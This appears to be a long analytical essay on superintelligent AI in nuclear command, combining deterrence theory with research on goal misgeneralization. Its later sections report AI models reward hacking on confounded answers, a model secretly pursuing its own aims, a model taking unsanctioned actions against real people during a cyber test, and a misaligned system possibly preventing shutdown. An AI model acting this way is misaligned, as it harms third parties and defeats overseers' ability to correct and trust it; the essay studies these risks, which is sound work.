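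Limits that experts take for granted are sometimes disproved. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved a hypothesis that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm only performs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it would be no help with 250 systems, or with anything else that fits in a computer's memory. P versus NP is still open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

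Removing limits on calculation can also make cooperation harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. Russell and Subramanian note that if players with unlimited computing power repeat the game a fixed number of times, their only equilibrium is betrayal. If the players are machines that are simple enough relative to the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Nuclear rivalries have no announced last round, so the result does not carry over directly, but it means we shouldn't assume that every limit Sagan described makes war more likely.

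### No data on nuclear war, and a rival just as able

Horowitz observes that there is no large data set of nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a flaw in the system. More simulation would not necessarily reduce that risk, because it makes an estimate more precise without making the underlying model more accurate.

Suppose a commander's model gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from some procedure, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A superintelligence could allow for this, but it would have to judge how far to distrust its own model without ever having seen a nuclear war.

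Operational experience with weaker AI systems is accumulating slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that putting AI into nuclear operations is for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This restraint is probably wise, but it means a state that later handed over command would have little operational evidence on which to base the decision.

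The rival will also try to mislead the commander. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that an opponent could feed a neural network data altered to make it misidentify its inputs with high confidence. A superintelligence should be much harder to fool, unless another superintelligence is trying to fool it. The Modern War Institute argues that advanced AI would help a side hide its forces as well as find the enemy's. The AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed or direct underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use decoys that copy the heat and radar signatures of real equipment.

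Against such a rival, a commander's attention is again limited, because each side can create puzzles as fast as the other can solve them. This could help deterrence. A commander that can't tell submarines from decoys can't be sure of destroying every submarine, and Waltz thought such doubt deters attackers. The same deception could also do harm by making a false attack look real, or by hiding a real one from the sensors that normally confirm there is no attack.

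### Better understanding against faster machines

Complexity in Perrow's sense depends partly on how capable the operator is, since interactions that baffle one operator may be plain to another. A superintelligence might have seen at once that an armed B-52 circling over Thule could crash and be mistaken for the attack it was there to confirm. But a state with such a commander would have less reason to keep its forces simple. It might add sensors, weapons and links until its forces were as complex as the commander could follow.

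Tight coupling depends on how fast a commander can think compared with how fast events move. Ten minutes of warning gives a president very little time, but a system that thinks a thousand times faster could do about a week's worth of human thinking in it. That advantage shrinks if the rival's forces also move at machine speed. The two commanders then form a larger system that nobody designed and that neither side can test as a whole before a crisis.

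Faster replies leave less time to stop an escalation, as a simple model shows. Suppose each side answers any rise in the other's alert level with a rise *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.8 for both, an accidental rise of 1 unit leads to further rises of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total never exceeds 5. If *k* is 1.2 for both, the twentieth reply is about 38 units. Human staffs that take an hour over each reply would need 20 hours to reach that level, so somebody would have time to telephone the other capital. Two machines that take a second over each reply would reach it in 20 seconds.

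Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when *k* is too high, and better understanding should lower *k*. One careful commander might be enough to stop the spiral. If one side's *k* is 1.2 and the other's is 0.5, each full round of responses multiplies the last rise by 0.6, so the rises die out. But a commander can safely keep *k* low only if its forces would survive being less ready than the enemy's.

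### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have already driven one another at high speed in stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 1,000 points below the previous day's close, with much of the drop occurring within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two American market regulators published the findings of their joint investigation that September.

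Their account begins with a fund manager that wanted protection against falling prices. At 2:32 p.m. the firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the program sell faster, although there were few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

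Each program did roughly what its owner designed it to do, and the damage came from how the programs interacted. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there soon began to recover. Some shares still traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades. People still argue about how much the fund manager's order contributed. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty. His fake orders worked the same way as the decoys a rival might use against a nuclear commander.

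Nuclear command differs from this case in several ways, some of them reassuring. The trading programs were simple and could not detect that they were part of a feedback loop, whereas a superintelligence probably would. Markets also depend on constant trading, so the traders who shut down their systems that afternoon left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. A nuclear commander that stops and waits usually makes everyone safer, provided its forces can survive an attack.

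Other differences make the nuclear case worse. The exchange could stop every trader at once because they all traded under its rules, but no authority can impose a five-second pause on two nuclear states. Nobody can cancel a nuclear explosion the next day. Engineers can also learn from millions of market interactions a day, while rival nuclear commanders might meet in a serious crisis only once in decades.

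States could build pauses into their own systems. The Modern War Institute recommends buffers, human overrides and policies that allow more time for decisions, since escalation could otherwise begin faster than people can judge it. A government is more likely to accept such delays if it trusts its second-strike force. Horowitz expects governments without that trust to take more dangerous risks with AI. Fear of losing a fast conventional war could also push them toward launch on warning or pre-delegation, which would remove the time a careful commander needs to decide.

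## Whether perfectly rational commanders would keep the peace

Waltz required only that leaders be sensitive to the harm a war would do them. Two rival states would far exceed that requirement if each had a superintelligent commander that never miscalculated, had no budget to protect and never mishandled a weapon. Most of what worried Sagan would be gone, but war would still be possible because even fully rational states can have reasons to fight each other.

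The political scientist Fearon (1995) set out those reasons in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starting from the fact that war is wasteful. For example, two players might be able to share $100 if they agree on how to split it, or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

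More generally, let w be one side's chance of winning, and let c and d be the damage a war would do to that side and its rival, as fractions of the prize's value. Both sides do better by settling if the first gets a share between w − c and w + d. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever war would damage both sides, they can divide the prize, and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

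Waltz wrote in 1959 that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon objected that the lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they fail to find a settlement that both would prefer to war. He thought a rational state might fail to find one because the stakes are indivisible, because its rival has secrets and a reason to bluff, or because of a commitment problem, in which at least one side can't credibly promise to keep the bargain.

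### Indivisible stakes and bluffing

The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, a prize that is hard to divide. Fearon doubted that many disputes are really indivisible. States can take turns, pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. A superintelligence should be very good at designing such deals. But Fearon thought the usual obstacle was domestic politics, so a public might still reject a compromise that its commander had worked out.

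Secrets are a more serious obstacle. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Two rational states with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't.

In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about both armies, put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not convince the Russians that they were mistaken, because they had no reason to believe a boast and revealing its plan would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

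A rational state may knowingly risk war when it can't tell how much its rival is willing to suffer. In one of Fearon's models, state A makes a single demand and state B either accepts or fights. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and war would cost A 10% of the prize's value. A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 40%, with every value equally likely. A could safely demand half the prize, but it does best on average by demanding 65%, which leads to war 37.5% of the time.

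Greater intelligence would prevent some wars of this kind. A rational government should lower its estimate of its own chances when a rival stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which one had. He suggested that bounded rationality might cause more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do. A superintelligence should be much better at judging relative power, but it would still have secrets and reasons to bluff.

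The AI itself might be one of those secrets. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet atomic test, but according to the Modern War Institute, there will probably be no equivalent way to detect a rival's first superintelligence.

Even a commander that understood all this might be unable to predict which crises would end in war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

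### A promise the rising side cannot make

A commitment problem can cause war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose a declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.4 in a few years. The prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the two states can divide the prize only after the balance of power has shifted.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it waits, its rival will have a 0.6 chance of winning and could expect 0.5 from a war, so the rival will not settle for less. That leaves at most 0.5 for the declining state, so it attacks now.

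Both sides would prefer a bargain. War now is worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the rising state, so it would promise its rival 0.65 and keep 0.35. But both know it would break this promise once it was strong enough to get 0.5 by fighting. War is rational here because the fall in the declining state's chance of winning (0.3) is greater than the combined cost of war (0.2). This result doesn't depend on the bias toward preventive war that Sagan found among officers.

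Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect its rival to attack. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger.

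Superintelligent commanders might be able to make promises that human governments can't. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broadly human abilities or better, could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood what commitments it had made. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the example above, the rising state's commander would have to show that it would still hand over 0.65 after the shift.

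DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the formal theory of such promises to agents with private information. A commander might, for instance, reveal its strength only if its rival had first committed not to exploit the information. Transparency between machines could therefore, in principle, address the problem of private information as well as that of broken promises.

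Sharing copies of their commanders would be hard for nuclear rivals to arrange. A state that receives a copy has to know that it is genuine and that the rival's government won't replace the original next year. The state that provides the copy lets its rival study how to deceive the original, much as Japan would have weakened its attack by explaining it to the Russians.

Waltz has a simpler answer, which is that a state would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear war. A state's chance of winning can't fall by more than 1, so if the two sides would together lose more than the prize is worth, no shift in power can make a preventive war worthwhile in this example. If each side would lose 1,000 times the value of the prize in a nuclear war, the declining state should accept 0.5, or even nothing, rather than fight.

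The exception is a first strike that could disarm the rival. Suppose such a strike would again be worth 0.6 to the declining state, minus 1,000 if the rival retaliates. The strike is better than the 0.5 available in peace only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 10,000. If each side could disarm the other, neither could trust the other not to strike first. They would be like the two gunslingers Fearon describes, who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

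In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), two Carnegie Endowment researchers doubt that AI could make a leader confident enough to launch a disarming first strike. Nobody can test such a strike in advance, and even 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do vast damage to the United States if it survived. A perfectly rational commander would also have to allow for flaws in its own model of the strike, which could easily put the risk of retaliation above 1 in 10,000.

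Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure that AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, partly because the weapons are simple and not networked. But they warn that a state that gained this ability could dictate terms to everyone else. Winter-Levy accepts that rivals' forces may at times be vulnerable if AI advances faster than they can adapt. Waltz's reply is therefore strong while both sides keep a second-strike force, but fails if either side loses it.

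### Rationality and values

The commanders in Waltz's reply consider a nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as the prize is good. That ratio reflects their values, which rationality does not determine. Under the earlier inequality, they are deterred when the chance of retaliation is above about 0.1%. For a commander that considers the war only 10 times as bad as the prize is good, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the real chance of retaliation is 5%, this commander will attack and Waltz's commanders will not, though none of them has made a mistake.

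A commander could behave this way even if it cared about its own cities. Fearon points out that the costs in his model are relative to the stakes. A commander that valued a disputed province a hundred times as much as other commanders did would therefore act the same way as one that cared a hundredth as much about its losses.

Waltz could assume that rulers want a country to rule. A superintelligence would want one only if it had been given that goal or needed the country for something else. It might want to protect the power stations and data centers it ran on, but that would give it much less reason to protect the population.

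Greater patience can also make war more likely. Suppose the prize yields a benefit of 1 every year, and the declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 now and 0.4 from next year, as before. In a longer version of Fearon's model, a rising state that can't bind itself can offer at most the whole prize for the first year. If war is destructive enough, the rising state will take everything from the second year on, because its rival would rather give up the prize than fight.

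A commander that values each year at 90% of the year before counts the prize as worth 10 in total. Fighting now is worth 7 minus the damage from the war, which is better than the offer of 1 if the damage is less than 6. If the commander values each year at 99% of the year before, the limit on damage rises to 69, and at 99.9% it rises to 699. A very patient commander might therefore fight a preventive war that most governments would consider far too destructive. This assumes that it counts the damage as a one-time loss. If it also counted the dead as a loss in every later year, the total damage would grow with its patience.

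### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear war would be so destructive that either side would rather give up the entire prize than fight, so the bargaining range covers all of it. This makes it hard to predict who will get what. Neither side can easily make a credible threat of deliberate nuclear war over, say, a border province, because carrying it out would be irrational.

Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to avoid an accident. Schelling described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking".

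If a state counts nuclear war as 1,000 times worse than losing the prize, even a 0.1% chance of accidental war cancels the value of winning. Winter-Levy uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States has limited leverage over Russia, despite having an economy about 15 times as large. On issues it cares about enough, Russia can always threaten moves that add a risk of escalation or of a nuclear accident. If this is right, some of the caution that Waltz admired came from the risk of accidents, which was Sagan's main worry.

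Flawless control would remove that risk. A state could then seize a small piece of disputed territory knowing that no nuclear war would follow unless the other commander deliberately started one, and a commander that looked only at future consequences would not start one. Even retaliation for an attack on the homeland could become doubtful. Waltz's argument relied on attackers being unable to count on the victim's restraint, but an attacker that had inspected a perfectly rational commander might be able to count on it.

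The commander could deliberately restore some risk without being careless. For example, it could announce that if enemy troops crossed a certain border, it would use a random number generator to decide whether to launch, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But the rival would have to believe that the commander would follow through if the result called for a launch, so the threat would again depend on whether the commander could bind itself in advance.

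### Automatic retaliation

A state can try to commit itself to retaliating by letting a machine start the process. The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, partly automated this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction* that once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions. If an attack cut off the leadership, the system would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

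*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Such a system makes a first strike on the leaders less attractive. It may also allow them to wait out an uncertain warning, since their deaths would not prevent a response.

The Modern War Institute reports that Russia still maintains Perimeter, a dead-hand system. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Goldstein and Salib think that fear of AGI could lead more states to adopt such systems, perhaps ones that launch unless someone regularly intervenes to stop them. They consider this extraordinarily dangerous because it would make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

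Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin keeps control of the launch decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects such an attack.

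In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. The second had about 1,060 participants and left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the third, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the ordinary one.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
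|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The effects were limited. In the first experiment, the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing it.

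In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which made the automated threat easier to believe than it would be in a real crisis. The AI also followed a fixed rule. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that an automated threat is credible because a computer does not care about the consequences of nuclear war unless someone programs it to. A superintelligent commander that cared about its country would have good reason to cancel the launch, so its threats might be less believable than those of a much simpler machine.

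A state could make its threats more believable by making its commander care less about losses. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI might change its own goals to become better at making threats and resisting blackmail. But a commander that counts the loss of its cities as a harm of 10 instead of 1,000 is also much harder to deter, because its rival's threats matter less to it.

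Both commanders might also make binding commitments, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AGIs' commitments could turn out to be incompatible. Suppose each commander has made an irrevocable promise, one to launch nuclear weapons if aircraft attack its troops in Estonia, and the other to send aircraft to attack those troops if they invade. If each made its promise before learning of the other's, an invasion would lead to nuclear war even if both commanders by then wanted to stop it.

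## Goals that training gets wrong

Waltz's reasoning would not apply to a commander that hardly minded losing cities, and a state could end up with one by accident. Engineers don't write goals into a modern AI system line by line. In reinforcement learning, they let the system try things, give each result a score, called the reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The system may come to pursue something other than what its makers meant the reward to teach.

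Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from incapacity, in which the system does nothing useful in a new situation, and from a badly written objective, which rewards the wrong thing. For instance, a commander rewarded for every day without a reported incident might suppress the reports and still receive the full reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a system scores badly even on the reward that trained it.

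### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The game generated many different levels, so the agent could not memorize a route, and it became good at reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

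The agent might have learned to go right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the end wall, and it kept running right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how well things are going, gave its highest scores to positions at the wall, so two parts of one small system had learned different wrong goals.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

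The researchers also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take a given path with the probability that a rule-following mechanism with no goal would take it. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, whereas one that got lost had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so nobody could run it on a superintelligence.

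The wrong goal in CoinRun was easy to prevent. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More training on the original levels doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that still misgeneralized after 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, because the coin was on the right in every one. Engineers have to notice a coincidence like this before they can remove it from the training data.

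### Why training can't choose between two goals

If two goals lead to the same action in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn an unintended goal in place of the intended one when the unintended goal is simpler to learn or is achieved more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

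Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed an idealized version. They treated a system as a mixture of fixed policies, or rules of behavior, with policy i having weight w_i. Training shifts weight toward whatever earns most, and policies that earn less than the best die out. Suppose policies i and j both earn the highest possible reward r\*, while the mixture as a whole currently averages r̄. The logarithm of w_i/w_j then grows at the rate

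(w_i − w_j)(r\* − r̄).

This is positive whenever policy i is ahead, so training widens its lead even though it is no better than policy j. A slight initial bias toward the wrong goal could therefore grow without reducing the system's reward.

They also built a language model to behave this way. It learned to answer as one of two invented characters. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. In a similar experiment with years as labels, a model trained on questions labeled 2025 underperformed on those labeled 2026 and 2027. The researchers designed these models to fail, so the experiments show that such failures are possible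 but not how common they are.

### Knowing the goal without having it

A superintelligence could still have the wrong goal. It would surely know that its makers wanted the coin, but knowing what someone wanted is different from wanting it. A biologist, for example, can understand exactly what evolution selected for and still use contraception.

A language-model counterpart of CoinRun produced the same separation. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. One of these models, Llama 3.1-8B, chose A 94% of the time when tested on shuffled answers and was right only 31% of the time. When trained on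 shuffled answers instead, the same model was right 82% of the time.

Some models still calculated the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. By one measure, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did this on about two-thirds of the questions. In one case, the reasoning explicitly rejected A before the model selected it.

The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, which gives the objection some support. A very capable system may learn the intended goal more easily than a small one. But size alone did not predict which models would resist, and all of these models were far weaker than the best current ones.

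Evidence about stronger models comes from simulated workplaces. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which a leading model understood its instructions, disagreed with them and secretly pursued its own aim. They deliberately searched for such cases, so the rates they report don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The institute found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be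 harmful. The model was still trying to complete its assigned task, so this is not clearly goal misgeneralization, but it shows that a model can recognize a limit without being restrained by it.

### A hypothetical commander trained on simulated crises

Horowitz's point that warning systems must train on simulated attacks applies even more strongly to a superintelligent commander, which would have to learn from simulations of whole crises, including how the rival behaves and how the crisis ends. Whoever writes the simulations decides which features of a crisis occur together, and may do so without noticing.

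Suppose a state trains its AI commander on 10,000 simulated crises to teach it restraint. In every crisis, the rival eventually sends reassuring signals, such as a hotline call or bombers returning to base. The commander holds its fire, the crisis ends peacefully, and the commander earns full reward. Its designers intend it to seek safety, but a commander that sought the reassuring signals instead would have earned the same reward in every crisis.

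In a real crisis the two goals could lead to different decisions. A rival might recall its bombers in view of satellites while preparing a missile attack. A commander whose goal was safety would look for the missiles, but one whose goal was the signals might stand down, because the recall would already have met its goal. A rival that discovered this could lower the chance of retaliation by staging such a display, which would shrink Waltz's margin.

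The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that raising the alert level usually made the rival call in the simulations, and that a damaged cable then cuts the real hotline. The commander might keep raising the alert level to prompt a call the rival cannot make. A cautious rival would see only a state preparing for war. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that over a long task, even a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

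The designers could make the signals false in 2% of the crises, so that the two goals earned different rewards in 200 of them. Any competent designer would probably think of this, since military deception is an old idea. Other coincidences would be harder to spot. Perhaps every simulated crisis ended within a month, or every simulated rival had a single leader who could order a stop. If 30 such features always accompanied safety and the designers varied 29 of them, the commander could still learn to seek the thirtieth.

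*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more general remedy. It trains an agent to minimize the largest gap between its result and the best achievable one, instead of maximizing average reward over a fixed set of situations, so rare cases count for more. Early results are promising, but the method does not yet prevent goal misgeneralization in every case. The paper also notes that making a system's abilities more robust without correcting its goal could make the problem worse.

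Asking the commander what it wants would not settle the question. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based on feedback about behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true, which in training are the same as honest answers. The theorem does not show how likely an honest agent is, and it does not cover methods that also look inside the system.

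### Compared with goal displacement

The agent that hoarded keys resembles the Air Force that crowded its bomber bases together to save on pipelines. In both cases, a proxy that was useful up to a point replaced the purpose it was supposed to serve. Sagan would have recognized both as goal displacement, but the causes differ. Budgets and habits kept the Air Force's rules in place, and some officers had an interest in defending them, whereas nobody gained from the hoarded keys. A state could therefore remove every private interest from its nuclear command and still get a commander with a displaced goal.

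A machine's wrong goal is also harder to see. RAND's analysts could read the Air Force's regulations and count the aircraft at each base. A neural network's goal isn't written down, and its behavior looks perfect as long as testing contains the same coincidence as training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behavior in new situations from its training history, using a few hidden variables that change as it learns. Its agents pursue simple objects, a task far removed from nuclear command.

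A machine seems easier to correct than a military organization once somebody has found the fault. Engineers can run the same crisis thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with the Strategic Air Command, and they don't have to bypass any generals. But retraining may not remove the fault everywhere. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 further training steps with the answers shuffled. Some models recovered, but two of the three runs of one small Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects.

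Corrections can have side effects too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on many others. A superintelligence also might not let anyone correct it. Langosco and colleagues note that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. By contrast, the officers who resisted RAND could delay a change, but their superiors could still order it.

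Horowitz adds that a state that completely trusted its warning algorithms might cut or remove its watch officers, leaving no one like Petrov to doubt the next false alarm. That would remove the outsider most likely to notice in time that the system had the wrong goal.

### Wrong goals or no steady goal

All of this assumes that an advanced AI fails by pursuing something consistently. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, hold that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to have the wrong goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a different pattern in existing models. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

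error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as it would if the model were pursuing a wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks ranged from science questions to programming. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

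These results suggest that erratic failure by a machine in a long, difficult crisis is more plausible than many accounts of superintelligence imply. They are weaker evidence against goal misgeneralization. The tasks had clear right answers and, unlike CoinRun, were not designed to separate the intended goal from a lookalike. The CoinRun agent's error would count mostly as bias, because it ran to the right nearly every time. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. Their models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

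The distinction matters for deterrence because each kind of failure needs different safeguards. Suppose a commander mistakes 10% of false alarms for real attacks. If its errors are random, the state can run it five times on each alarm and follow the majority, which will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If it always misreads one kind of false alarm that makes up 10% of the total, all five runs will agree and the error rate will stay at 10%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias staying the same.

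Averaging several judgments works for an alarm, because the state can wait for the vote before it acts. It works less well over a whole crisis. Once a commander has sent its submarines to sea and the rival has seen them go, the commander can't undo the move, so random errors can accumulate from one move to the next.

Threats also affect the two kinds of failure differently. A rival can still deter a commander with a steady wrong goal if it knows what the commander values and can threaten to destroy it. What the commander values may be hard to discover, and may not be a city. Waltz's theory applies better to this kind of commander, but only if its goal gives it something to lose. An erratic launch serves no goal, so no threat of retaliation can discourage it. Such a launch is closer to the accidents that worried Sagan, and the best protection is again a force that can survive an attack.

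### What a developer can rule out

Current models offer some grounds for optimism. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most of them "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also allows that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which matters here because a nuclear crisis would be such a context.

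*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A superintelligent commander would not have limited capabilities, so the main reason for judging the risk low would no longer apply.

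## Factions and coordination failures among AI agents

A state could divide nuclear command among many AI agents, with some reading sensors, some planning and some running communications. Even if each agent had the goal its makers intended, the group could still do something nobody wanted. Sagan blamed much of the danger in human militaries on parochial interests, and agents might develop something similar by forming factions, which are groups within one system whose members cooperate with each other more than the common task warrants.

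### Why copies might have nothing to fight about

Copies of one AI model have no careers and no obvious use for a bigger budget, so they may not compete for money and missions as bomber crews and submariners did. Dwarkesh's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines copying an AI chief executive into every management job. Such a company would have no principal–agent problem, the gap between what employees want and what the company wants. The copies could also pass everything they learned to a central AI, which would know far more about the company than any human executive does.

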